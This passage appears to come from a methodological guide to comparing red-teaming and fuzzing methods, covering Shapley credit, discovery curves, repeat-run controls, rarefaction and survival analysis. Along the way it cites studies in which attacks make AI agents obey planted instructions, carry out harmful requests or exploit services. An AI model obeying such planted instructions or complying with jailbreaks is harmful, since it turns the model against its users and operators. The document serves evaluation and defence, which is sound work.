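The formula also needs *N*, which is known for a fixed list but not for an open-ended search. Substituting the number of failures found so far biases the comparison, because any two methods would then appear to overlap no more than chance predicts. If two methods find *a* and *b* failures and share *k*, their union has *a* + *b* − *k* failures, so the expected overlap would be *ab* / (*a* + *b* − *k*). This is never smaller than *k*, because *ab* − *k*(*a* + *b* − *k*) equals (*a* − *k*)(*b* − *k*), which is never negative. For A and B, the expected number would rise from 3 to 30/7, or about 4.3, and the observed 4 would look low. Estimating *N* from the overlap of the same two methods doesn't solve the problem, since the simplest estimates assume the methods are independent.

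### Giving each method credit

Pairwise indices don't measure how much each method contributes to a portfolio, a group of methods whose findings are pooled. Researchers have studied these contributions in detail for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be made true. Different solvers do well on different formulas, so a group can beat the best single solver.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, argue for judging a solver by its marginal contribution, which is the portfolio's performance with the solver minus its performance without it. If we measure a set of red-teaming methods by the number of distinct failures they find, a method's marginal contribution is its exclusive count, the number of failures that only it found. The SAT competitions of 2005 and 2007 had already used a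 similar idea, a "purse" score that rewarded solving problems no other solver could. Under this score in 2007, TTS won a silver medal for solving 39 problems, 12 of them unsolved by any other solver, while Minisat won a bronze for solving 72.

Xu and colleagues applied their measure to SATzilla, a program that picks a solver for each problem. A solver called Sol finished 11th of 24 in its competition category, but without it SATzilla would have solved 8.1% fewer problems. In another category, EagleUP was responsible for over half of the problems SATzilla solved, but its marginal contribution was only 2.2% because similar solvers could handle most of the same problems.

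Leave-one-out credit undervalues methods that are nearly the same. Suppose a method D joins the worked example and finds exactly what C finds. Removing either C or D alone loses no failures, because the other still finds f8 and f9. Both get zero credit, although removing both would lose two failures. Xu and colleagues saw this with two versions of the March solver, whose marginal contributions were 0.0% and 0.2% individually and 4.0% as a pair.

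Huang's checks have the same problem. The outcome check has 7 exclusive runs and the monitor that imitates it has 6, but removing both would lose 54 runs, because both also flagged 41 runs that no other check flagged.

Rahwan and Michalak (2013), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measure Contributions in Algorithm Portfolios*, proposed the Shapley value as a better measure. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, developed the proposal and tested it on four years of SAT competitions.

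The Shapley value adds methods to the portfolio one at a time and averages each method's contribution over all possible orders. Huang's rule checker adds 338 runs if it comes first, 160 if it follows the outcome check, and 95 if it comes last. A method's standalone performance is its contribution when it comes first, and its leave-one-out credit is its contribution when it comes last.

For counts of distinct failures, a shortcut is to split the credit for each failure equally among the methods that found it. This works because only the first of those methods to join adds the failure to the count, and each is equally likely to be first. Method A gets a third of f1, half each of f2, f3, f4 and f6, and all of f5, for a total of 3.33.

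| Method | Failures found | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3.33 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2.83 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 9 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the nine failures in the union. Fréchette and colleagues list four properties, including this one, and only the Shapley value has all four. Under the other three, a method that never adds anything gets zero credit, methods that add the same amount to every group get equal credit, and a method's credits under two performance measures add up to its credit under the sum of those measures.

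Ranking by Shapley value can give a very different order from ranking by leave-one-out credit or by number of problems solved. In the 2014 competition, SparrowToRiss solved no problem that every other solver missed, so its leave-one-out credit was almost zero, but it had the highest Shapley value in its track because many of the problems it solved had few other solvers. In 2013, minipure solved the third-fewest problems in its track but had the second-highest Shapley value. For Huang's four checks, Shapley values and leave-one-out credits give the same order but different amounts of credit. The Shapley values, calculated from the combination counts, are about 190 runs for the rule checker, 94 for the outcome check, 72 for the monitor and 52 for the support check, while the leave-one-out credits are 95, 7, 6 and 5.

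Copies also distort the Shapley value. When D, the copy of C, is added to the worked example, C and D get 1.58 each. Their total is 3.17, more than the 2.83 that C had before, although the union still has nine failures. The extra comes from A and B, whose shares of f1 and f3 shrink. If developers compete for credit, they can gain by entering several versions of one method. Testers can prevent this by treating similar methods as a single entry, much as Xu and colleagues did when they measured groups of similar solvers.

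Leave-one-out credit is the loss from removing one method from the current portfolio, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to stop running that method. The Shapley value is better for describing how much each method contributed to a joint result. Neither is enough to choose a portfolio, because that choice also depends on what the methods cost and what else the money could buy.

### Counting near-duplicate attacks

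Some methods produce hundreds of successful attacks that are variations on one idea. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the effective number of distinct attacks in such a collection. Their attacks combine components from a common pool, and the similarity of two attacks is the Jaccard index of their component lists, excluding components that every attack has. They also weight each attack by its estimated probability of passing both a quick test on 8 requests and a full test on 103, so attacks that fail add little or nothing to the total.

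The effective number of attacks is the square of the total weight divided by a sum over all ordered pairs of attacks, including each attack paired with itself. Each pair adds the product of the two attacks' weights and the similarity between the attacks. For *n* equally weighted attacks with an average similarity *r* between different attacks, this is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Ten such attacks count as 10 if they have no components in common, 10 / 5.5 (about 1.8) if their average similarity is 0.5, and 1 if their components are identical.

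Timm and colleagues use the result to adjust their estimate of the cost of finding an attack that works on most requests in an area such as chemical weapons. They multiply the cost by a redundancy factor, which is about 5.5 in the last example (10 / 1.8), because they reason that a model with one weakness found ten times is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

Comparing attacks by their components shows how similarly they are built, but not how much their results overlap. Two attacks with the same components may succeed on different requests because their wording differs, and attacks may also exploit the same weakness without sharing any components. Testers can easily compare component lists before running any attacks. But attacks written freely by people don't come with such a list, and a list may misdescribe what an attack contains, as *AutoPI* found with its own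 record of techniques.

The formula also works with overlap of results. If the similarity of two methods is the Jaccard index of their failure sets, and all methods have equal weight, then A, B and C count as 9 / (3 + 2 × (0.57 + 0.25 + 0.13)), or about 1.8 methods. A large gap between the effective number of methods calculated from ingredients and the number calculated from results is worth investigating. If ten attacks look different but succeed on the same requests, they may all exploit a single weakness in the target.

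### Weighting failures by severity

All of these counts give a rude reply the same weight as a working recipe for a weapon. To account for severity, testers can weight each failure and sum the weights wherever the formulas above count failures. Suppose f5 has a weight of 10 and the other failures have a weight of 1. A's leave-one-out credit rises from 1 to 10, while B's stays at 1 and C's at 2, so removing A now lowers the total most. A's Shapley value rises from 3.33 to 12.33. The Jaccard index of A and C falls from 0.25 to 2/17, or 0.12, because A found f5 and C didn't.

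Two methods may also find the same failure at different levels of severity. For example, one may get the target to give vague advice while the other gets full instructions. Fréchette and colleagues handle the equivalent case, in which solvers solve the same problem at different speeds, by giving a group the best score any member achieved. If A's version of a failure has severity 3 and C's has severity 10, the pair scores 10. A and C split the first 3 points equally and C gets the other 7, so A's Shapley credit is 1.5 and C's is 8.5.

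The weights are a judgement, and changing them can change the ranking, so testers should fix them before the run and also publish the unweighted counts. Fréchette and colleagues' scoring rule suggests a way to make the weights less arbitrary. They wanted speed to matter only as a tie-breaker, so they made the speed bonuses so small that all of them together could never outweigh one additional solved problem. Testers who think that no number of minor failures equals one severe failure can do the same, for example by giving severe failures a weight of 1,000 when there are fewer than 1,000 minor failures, each of weight 1. Testers who can't agree on weights can report the exclusive and shared counts separately for each severity level.

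## How the counts change with the sample budget

All the counts so far for methods A, B and C come from stopping at 1,000 queries. If the testers had stopped at 200, they would have drawn different conclusions about which methods are redundant. A simple probability model explains why and gives the overlap to expect by chance alone.

### The discovery curve

Suppose each of a method's queries has the same probability *p*, called the hit rate, of triggering a particular failure. One query misses with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent queries all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The method therefore finds the failure within *n* queries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hit rate of 0.01, that probability is about 10% after 10 queries, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

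The expected size of the failure set is the sum of these probabilities over all the target's failures, *S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ], where *p*ᵢ is the hit rate for failure *i*. The graph of *S*(*n*) against *n* is the discovery curve. It never falls, and on average each query adds fewer new failures than the one before.

The formula comes from work on software testing that borrows from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats test inputs as animals caught in a survey and the behaviours they reveal as species. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) applies the formula to blackbox fuzzers, which generate each input without regard to what earlier inputs did. Best-of-N is a red-teaming method of this kind because its alterations are random.

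Most other red-teaming methods adapt, which breaks the assumption that queries are independent and hit rates constant. A search that builds on its successes raises its hit rate for similar failures and has fewer queries left for others. A search that avoids repeating itself lowers its hit rate for similar failures and has more queries left for others. Two runs of the same method can also diverge because of early luck. For adaptive methods, testers therefore have to measure the curve over several complete runs. The formula is still a useful guide to the curve's shape, since Böhme and Falk found that the curves of two adaptive fuzzers looked much like the predicted ones.

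### Exclusive discoveries that do not last

If A and B each send *n* queries in independent runs, and their hit rates for a given failure are *a* and *b*, the probability that only A finds it is [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ](1 − *b*)ⁿ. Summing this probability over all failures gives the expected number that only A finds.

The first factor rises towards 1 as the budget grows, while the second falls towards 0 unless *b* is zero. The product therefore rises and then falls. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.002, the probabilities are:

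| Queries per method | Only A has found it | Only B has found it | Both have | Neither has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 180 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

The chance that only A has found the failure peaks at about 180 queries. A tester who stopped there would probably record it as one that only A finds, although B has an 86% chance of finding it by 1,000 queries. Many failures that appear exclusive to one method would also be found by the other with more queries.

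The height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two hit rates, and the number of queries needed to reach it depends on their size. If both rates were ten times lower, the peak would still be 0.58 but would come at about 1,800 queries. When the budget is large enough that results for the common failures have stopped changing, some rarer failures will therefore be at their peak.

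A failure stays exclusive to A only if *b*, B's chance of hitting it on each query, is zero or so small that B is unlikely to find it within any realistic budget. If *b* were one in 100,000, B would still have a 99% chance of missing the failure after 1,000 queries. The hit rate is exactly zero when a method cannot produce the necessary input. For example, a method that writes only in English will never find a failure that only Zulu prompts trigger.

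The worked example shows the same pattern. The table below applies different stopping points to the discovery times given earlier:

| Queries per method | Only A | Only B | Only C | Found by at least one | Jaccard index, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | f3 | none | none | 3 | 0.67 |
| 200 | f4 | none | none | 4 | 0.50 |
| 400 | f5 | none | f8 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 700 | f5 | f6, f7 | f8 | 8 | 0.43 |
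| 1,000 | f5 | f7 | f8, f9 | 9 | 0.57 |

At 200 queries, C looks redundant because A has already found both of C's failures. By 1,000 queries, C has two exclusive failures. A has one exclusive failure in every row, but it is first f3, then f4, then f5. B found f4 at query 300, so f4 was no longer exclusive to A. Because an exclusive count can stay the same while the failures it counts all change, testers should both count and list the exclusive failures at several budgets.

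### Why new failures become expensive

Böhme and Falk studied how fast discovery slows down by running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four CPU-years in total. They found that multiplying the number of inputs by a constant factor adds a roughly constant number of discoveries. If the first doubling of the budget brings one new vulnerability, the next doubling brings about one more. For a set of 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, a linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in additional vulnerabilities found.

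The researchers report that finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time takes twice as many machines, but finding more vulnerabilities in the same time takes exponentially more machines. They simulated the larger fleets by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by a scaling factor, assuming that machines share their discoveries without overhead. The claim about halving the time follows directly from that calculation, whereas the exponential growth in machines needed for new discoveries reflects the measured shape of the curves.

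Each doubling of the sample budget may reveal about the same number of new failures because hit rates vary over many orders of magnitude. A failure with hit rate *p* typically appears after about 1/*p* queries. If as many failures have hit rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on down, each doubling reveals roughly one more of these equal-sized groups. The pattern fails if all failures are equally likely or only one remains to be found.

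Some curves also departed from the rule. On three of six programs tested with the fuzzer AFL, the number of inputs worth keeping grew even more slowly than the rule predicts. On another, libxml2, code coverage unexpectedly picked up late in the run, so a flat stretch does not prove that further searching would find nothing new. These results all concern ordinary software, so testers of a language model should plot their own curve against the logarithm of the budget before relying on the rule.

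Where the rule does hold, it also predicts the number of exclusives. Two independent runs of *n* queries by one non-adaptive method are equivalent to a single run of 2*n* queries. If doubling the budget adds *d* failures, each run will therefore find, on average, *d* failures that the other misses, however large *n* is. More generally, if A's hit rate for every failure is *r* times B's, and the rates are small, A will have about *d* × log₂(1 + *r*) exclusives. For *r* = 5, this is about 2.6*d*, even though B could find all of them with enough queries.

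### The repeat-run control

Two runs of the same method don't find exactly the same failures, so the overlap between two methods is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a repeat-run control, testers get this baseline by running each method several times with the same budget and measuring the overlap between its runs.

If every failure has the same hit rate *p*, a run of *n* queries finds a given failure with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two runs of the same method both find it with probability *q*², and at least one finds it with probability 2*q* − *q*², so their expected Jaccard index is about *q* / (2 − *q*). With *p* = 0.01, this baseline is about 0.05 at 10 queries, 0.46 at 100, and 0.99 at 500. An index of 0.46 between two different methods is therefore no evidence of a difference at 100 queries, but strong evidence at 500.

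Fixing the random seed does not remove the need for repeat runs. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, explains that fuzzing runs with the same seed can still diverge, because tiny differences in execution time change which inputs the fuzzer favours and later steps amplify the difference. Even a perfectly reproducible run would give the same result each time, so repeating it would not show how much of that result was due to chance.

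*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI code reviewers repeat their findings. Five configurations of Claude models each reviewed ten small JavaScript applications five times, with the same prompt. Together they made 161 distinct findings outside a reference list of vulnerabilities. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five repeats, 59 in two to four, and 22 in all five. Based on this distribution, two runs of one configuration would have a Jaccard index of about 0.37 on these findings. Someone who mistook the two runs for different methods would conclude that they complement each other well.

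Snyk sells a competing scanner and built the reference list with it, so a finding outside the list is not necessarily wrong. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database vulnerability that the list lacked, and the researchers think it is probably real. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar vulnerability in a function that never queries a database, so a finding can recur in every run and still be wrong.

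Findings that matched the list were much more stable than those outside it, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five repeats. Part of this difference may come from the counting rules. A finding matched the list if it had the right vulnerability type, whereas a finding outside the list counted as recurring only if the type, file and line all agreed. Stability also varied between configurations, so each method needs its own control. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort made only five findings outside the list, and all recurred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort made 60, of which 37 appeared once.

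With five runs each of two methods, testers can calculate the overlap for 10 pairs of runs within each method and 25 pairs across methods. If runs of different methods overlap about as much as runs of the same method, testers have no evidence that the methods find different failures.

A permutation test can check whether a difference between methods is larger than chance would produce. McCarthy, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Sampling Bias From Abundance Shows That Different Methods Catch Different Wild Bees*, used one to compare pan-trap samples with samples from hand nets and from vane traps. They repeatedly reassigned the samples to methods at random and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. In both comparisons, the difference was well beyond chance.

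The number of runs limits what this test can detect. With three runs per method, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.1. Four runs per method allow 35 splits, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03, and five allow 126 splits, which lowers it to about 0.008. Testers who use the conventional 5% threshold therefore need at least four runs of each method.

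### Curves from real red-teaming runs

Published curves often count successes without merging them into distinct failures. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for harm when an agent carries out harmless requests across several online services. They compared it with two earlier methods, STAC and TRACE. Each method produced 1,000 scenarios, 250 for each of four target models. X-AgentRed ended with 192 successes, STAC with 105 and TRACE with 27, and X-AgentRed led at every budget the researchers measured.

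X-AgentRed ran five rounds of 200 scenarios, which produced 33, 48, 32, 38 and 41 successes. The cumulative count shows no sign of leveling off, but it would also grow steadily if the method kept finding the same failure. The 192 successes came from 190 distinct planned sequences of tools, though Jung and colleagues caution that this measures structural variety, not distinct causes. After a success, the system creates variants that keep the steps responsible for the harm. These variants succeeded 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for scenarios sampled at random. The simple formula leaves out this kind of change in hit rate, and merging successes by cause might remove many of the extra ones.

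The three methods had equal numbers of scenarios, but writing each scenario took about 22 model calls for X-AgentRed, 55 for STAC and 103 for TRACE. X-AgentRed's lead would be even larger if successes were counted per model call. But the target made an average of 23.2 tool calls per scenario under X-AgentRed and 7.8 under STAC, so STAC had more successes per 1,000 tool calls, about 13, compared with about 8 for X-AgentRed. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so there is no repeat-run baseline.

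*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit affects the curve. It describes a system that attacks personal agents that keep files and memories between sessions. The system's total of successful attacks rose steadily as it generated more samples. Its taxonomy has nine kinds of harm and twelve strategies, or 108 combinations. Within the first 500 successes, the system had covered every kind of harm and every strategy, along with more than 95 of the combinations for attacks that start from an agent whose stored files already contain malicious instructions. For these attacks, the count of successes kept rising after the count of combinations had nearly reached its maximum.

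Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, count distinct items instead. They tested customer-service agents in conversations with simulated users, and counted the tasks on which an agent failed at least once. The standard approach repeats each conversation from the beginning. Their system, DIVERT, also creates branches. It returns to a message that seems likely to affect the outcome, replaces it with a different one, and continues from there. The results for an airline agent running on GPT-OSS-120B include:

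| Full conversations per task | Branches per task | Tasks with a failure | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 203,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 388,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 715,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 473,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 43 | 1.0 million |
| 4 | 8 | 46 | 1.9 million |

Plain repetition reached 40 failing tasks after four conversations and was still at 40 after six. Branching reached 40 with about a third fewer tokens, and 43 with slightly fewer tokens than the six full conversations used. The plateau therefore reflects a limit of plain repetition, since the target had more failures to find.

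A variant of DIVERT that branched without rewording the user's message found more failures per token than full conversations did (15.1 versus 13.6 per 100,000 tokens, averaged over three domains). But it found failures on fewer tasks (75 versus 78) when each approach produced 12 conversations per task. The complete DIVERT system did better on both measures, with 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens and failures on 81 tasks. Some of the recorded failures may result from errors by the simulated user. In the airline tests, an automated check found that about 28% of the ordinary simulated messages and 25% of the branched ones strayed from the user's intended request.

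### Comparing methods with unequal budgets

If the runs are already over and one method had a larger budget, testers can scale down the longer run, since extrapolating the shorter one is risky. Ecologists call this scaling down rarefaction, and use it to calculate how many species they would expect to find in a random subset of the larger sample.

Suppose a method produced *n* findings, and *X*ᵢ of them showed failure *i*. A random subset of *m* findings misses that failure with probability C(*n* − *X*ᵢ, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*), where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. The expected number of distinct failures in the subset is the number in all *n* findings minus the sum of these probabilities over all failures. *Estimating the Richness of a Population When the Maximum Number of Classes Is Fixed* credits this estimator to Smith and Grassle (1977).

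For example, suppose one method has eight findings, five of one failure, two of a second and one of a third. Another method has four findings that cover three failures. Both methods found three failures, but from samples of different sizes. Four findings drawn at random from the first method's eight always include the first failure, but they miss the second with probability 15/70 and the third with probability 35/70. On average they cover 3 − 50/70, or about 2.3, failures, compared with three for the second method, so the second method's findings are more varied.

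In the bee study, McCarthy and colleagues found that pan traps caught 243 species among 13,632 bees, while vane traps caught 104 species among 1,257 bees. Scaling the pan-trap catch down to 1,257 bees by rarefaction reduced its expected total to 131 species, so about four fifths of the original gap came from the number of bees caught. Rarefaction can also widen a gap. In a separate comparison, hand nets caught fewer bees than pan traps but more species, 205 versus 170. At equal sample sizes, the figures were 205 and 160.

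Red-team testers have to decide whether to compare methods at equal numbers of findings or equal numbers of queries. McCarthy and colleagues equalised the number of bees because an hour of netting and a day of trapping have no common unit of effort. Red-teaming methods can usually be compared by number of queries. Equalising queries shows what each method would have found with the same budget, so a higher success rate counts in a method's favour. Equalising findings removes that advantage and compares only how varied the successes are.

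The same calculation works for failures that only A finds. For each failure, testers multiply the probability that a random *m* of A's queries include a hit by the probability that a random *m* of B's do not, and add up the products. They can do this only if their logs record every hit, not just the first for each failure.

Random subsets are appropriate only when the order of the queries doesn't matter. In an adaptive search, query 900 may exist only because query 300 succeeded, and a random subset could include the later query without the earlier one. For these searches, testers should cut the longer log off at the smaller budget and count the failures found by then. If they have several runs, they can average the counts at that budget.

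## Measuring time-to-discovery

Comparing methods at a single budget treats a failure found at query 10 like one found at query 900. Someone deciding which method to run first, or when to stop, needs to know the difference. Testers can measure time-to-discovery for the first failure of any kind, for one particular failure, or for a chosen share of the union. The worked example gives these times in queries:

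| Measure | Method A | Method B | Method C | All three in parallel, queries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure of any kind | 10 | 40 | 150 | 10 |
| Failure f6 | 800 | 600 | over 1,000 | 600 |
| Three of the nine failures | 60 | 300 | 350 | 60 |
| Six of the nine failures | 800 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 400 |

### Time to the first failure

Time to the first failure is enough when a single failure determines a decision, for example when a developer will delay a release until that failure is fixed. This measure also suits targets that rarely fail. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it when testing well-trained control programs, such as one that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their method, which favours difficult tasks and spreads its tests out, needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find the first failure.

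*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses other models' past results to predict which questions a target model will get wrong. On maths problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, all six versions of the system needed fewer than 8 samples on average to find a first failure, while random methods needed 11 to 27. The gap was much smaller on questions that require implicit reasoning, where three of the six versions needed more samples than the simplest random generator. The sample counts also exclude the work of collecting the other models' results.

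If queries are independent, the average wait for a first failure is 1 divided by the failure rate. One version of ProEval made the target fail on 31.3% of its maths problems, which predicts a wait of 3.2 samples, and the actual average was 3.3. Random generation, however, had a 7.3% failure rate, which predicts about 14 samples, but it took 27.

A single false alarm can make the measured time-to-discovery too short. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs, it will report a first failure after ten queries on average, even if the target has no failures. Testers should therefore confirm a finding before they count it as the first discovery.

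### Time to a particular failure or a share of the union

When two methods find the same failure, the time each takes shows whether one finds it sooner. For example, methods A and B both find f6, but B finds it 200 queries earlier.

A failure's time is the time of the earliest finding in its merged group, so coarser merging shortens the times. If f1 and f3 turned out to be one weakness, method C's time for it would be 150, the earlier of the two. Testers who log the time of every query can recalculate the times if the merging rule changes. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software built into devices, for example, identifies the bugs after the run and takes their times from the fuzzer's logs. It also credits each input with only the first bug it triggers, because later ones may be consequences of the first. The same caution applies to a long conversation with an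 agent, where an early failure may cause later ones.

Time to a share of the union measures how quickly a method finds a given share of the failures found by all the methods combined. Testers can calculate it only after every method has finished, and adding a method can change it by enlarging the union. Running all three methods in parallel finds six failures after 400 queries each, or 1,200 in total, whereas A alone needs 800. But A doesn't find a seventh failure within its budget, while the parallel runs find one after 600 queries each.

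Wei and colleagues instead report a discovery rate, the number of unique validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. This rate depends heavily on when the run stops. Method A finds three failures in its first 100 queries, a rate of 30 per 1,000, but it finds only six failures in the full 1,000 queries.

### Why misses cannot be dropped

For each "never" in the worked example, the true time is unknown but longer than 1,000 queries. Statisticians call such a time right-censored. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives the example of an earlier evaluation, which reported that the fuzzer AFL found no bugs in the program objdump after six hours. In longer runs, AFL did seem to find bugs.

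Averaging only the recorded times favours methods that miss the hard failures. Method A's six discoveries took 236 queries on average. Suppose method E is a copy of A that stops after 100 queries. It finds f1, f2 and f3 in an average of 32 queries, so it looks seven times as fast as A. If each miss is counted as 1,000 queries, the averages over all nine failures are 491 for A and 677 for E, which puts A correctly ahead.

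The 400-run penetration-testing study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, shows the same effect in real data. Each model had up to 25 iterations per run to break into three services. The study averages the time to first exploit over only the runs that achieved one. The fourth column below counts the other runs as 25 iterations.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, of 100 | Average iteration of first exploit, successful runs | Average with misses counted as 25 | Runs that exploited all three services | Different paths |
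|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 56 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 77 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 25 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 4.0 | see below | 61 | 28 |

In successful runs, all four models take about the same time to reach a first exploit, although they differ greatly in reliability and in the variety of their paths. Including unsuccessful runs moves qwen from slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini to far behind it.

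Claude's misses need different treatment. Its 31 runs without an exploit ended early because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, so counting them as 25 iterations would blame the model for an outage. Gemini's eight misses, by contrast, came from the model giving up when a scan suggested that the target was offline. Giving up is part of how a method behaves, so those runs should count as full-length misses. (Claude also ran at a higher sampling temperature, so its number of paths isn't comparable with the others.)

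### Survival curves and the restricted mean

The Kaplan-Meier estimator handles runs that end at different times. It produces a survival curve, which shows the probability that a failure is still undiscovered after a given amount of budget. Suppose a method searches for one failure in five runs of up to 1,000 queries. Three runs find it, at queries 100, 300 and 700. An outage ends another run at query 200, and the last run reaches 1,000 without finding it.

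1. At query 100, one of five active runs finds the failure, so the curve falls from 1 to 4/5, or 0.80.
2. At query 200, the outage removes a run. The curve stays at 0.80, but only three runs are still searching.
3. At query 300, one of those three finds the failure, and the curve falls to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53.
4. At query 700, one of the remaining two finds it, and the curve falls to 0.53 × 1/2, or 0.27, where it stays.

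The curve's height at any time is the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all discovery times up to then, where *n* is the number of runs still searching just before each discovery time and *d* is the number that find the failure at that time.

The area under the curve up to the budget is the restricted mean, which is the average time-to-discovery with every time capped at the budget. Here it is 100 × 1 + 200 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.53 + 300 × 0.27, or about 553 queries. Averaging only the three successful runs would give 367 queries.

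The estimator assumes that the reason a run ended is unrelated to how close it was to success. This is usually true when an outage ends the run, but not when a tester stops because the search looks hopeless.

If every run lasts for the full budget, the restricted mean is the average discovery time, with misses counted as the full budget. Testers can also average over failures instead of runs. For the nine failures found in the worked example, the restricted means are about 491 queries for A, 637 for B and 733 for C. Running all three in parallel and taking the earliest time for each failure gives a mean of 352 queries per method, or about 1,055 queries across all three.

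The restricted mean counts a miss as 1,000 queries even if the method would need a million to find the failure. It also depends on which failures are on the list. Without method C, f8 and f9 would drop off the list and A's mean would fall to 345. Testers should therefore report the number of misses alongside the mean. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023), which compares fuzzers over ten 72-hour runs, marks bugs that a fuzzer never found with a separate symbol so that readers don't confuse them with bugs whose mean is 72 hours.

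Medians can be censored as well. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to conversations in which a language model faces adversarial pressure. The median high-risk conversation lasted about four rounds. The low-risk median was about eight, but the test ended there, so the true figure could be higher. Similarly, Method C found only four of the nine failures, so its median over all nine is known only to exceed 1,000.

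### From fuzzing to red teaming

Fuzzing researchers used survival analysis well before it appeared in tests of AI agents. *Magma* (2020) describes a benchmark of 118 known bugs put back into seven widely used programs. It ran seven fuzzers on each program ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days. Because some runs never found a given bug, *Magma* followed an approach from a 2017 thesis by Jonas Wagner and drew a Kaplan-Meier curve for each bug.

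The benchmark records when a fuzzer first reaches the faulty code and when it first triggers the bug. In one case, every fuzzer reached a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within about 10 seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average. Someone testing an AI agent could similarly record when the agent first reads a planted instruction and when it first obeys one. A long gap would suggest that the method's attacks reach the agent easily but are hard to make work.

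Which fuzzer was fastest depended on the length of the run. In the 24-hour runs, honggfuzz was generally the fastest to trigger bugs. In the seven-day runs, MOPT-AFL triggered 11 additional bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz triggered. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) also found that rankings shifted as runs grew from one hour to 24 hours, and recommended runs of at least eight hours for its set of programs.

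*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI agents. Its system, STING, tries up to ten strategies to make an agent carry out a harmful request, with up to ten conversational turns per strategy. The study records which strategy succeeds first and treats a request as censored if all ten fail.

The restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD) summarises the results by adding up the shares of requests broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. A request therefore scores 10 points if the first strategy breaks it, 1 if only the tenth does and 0 if none does, and the RMJD is the average over all requests. If two methods each break 60% of requests, one whose successes all come on the first strategy scores 6, and one whose successes all come on the tenth scores 0.6.

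Talokar and colleagues also estimate hazard ratios. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all earlier ones have failed. They compare each language with English on the same request, so differences in difficulty between requests don't distort the result. With Qwen3-Next as the target, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (a 95% confidence interval). Testers could compare red-teaming methods in the same way. But a single ratio is adequate only if one method's advantage stays constant as the budget grows, and it may not, since the leading method on Magma changed.

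### Choosing a unit of cost

| Unit | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Testing a service that limits queries | The attacker's computing costs, judging and human time |
| Attacker tokens | Comparing methods that use the same attacking model | The target's costs, and price differences between models |
| Money | Planning a budget | Delays before a release |
| Wall-clock time | Meeting a deadline | The number of machines running at once |
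| Human hours | Teams short of skilled testers or reviewers | Computing costs, and differences in skill |

Which method ranks higher can depend on whether the budget is measured in queries or dollars. Suppose method A costs 3 cents per query because it uses an expensive attacking model, and method B costs 1 cent per query. With 1,000 queries each, A finds six failures and B finds five. With $10 each, A can run only 333 queries and finds four failures, while B can still run 1,000 and finds five.

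*AgenticRed* (2026) compares two automatically designed attack systems on seven commercial and open-weight models. One system had the higher success rate on all seven but also needed more queries per success. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, its success rate was 48%, with 736 queries per success, compared with 44% and 53 queries for the other system. Part of the gap in queries may arise because the first system succeeded on harder requests that the other failed on.

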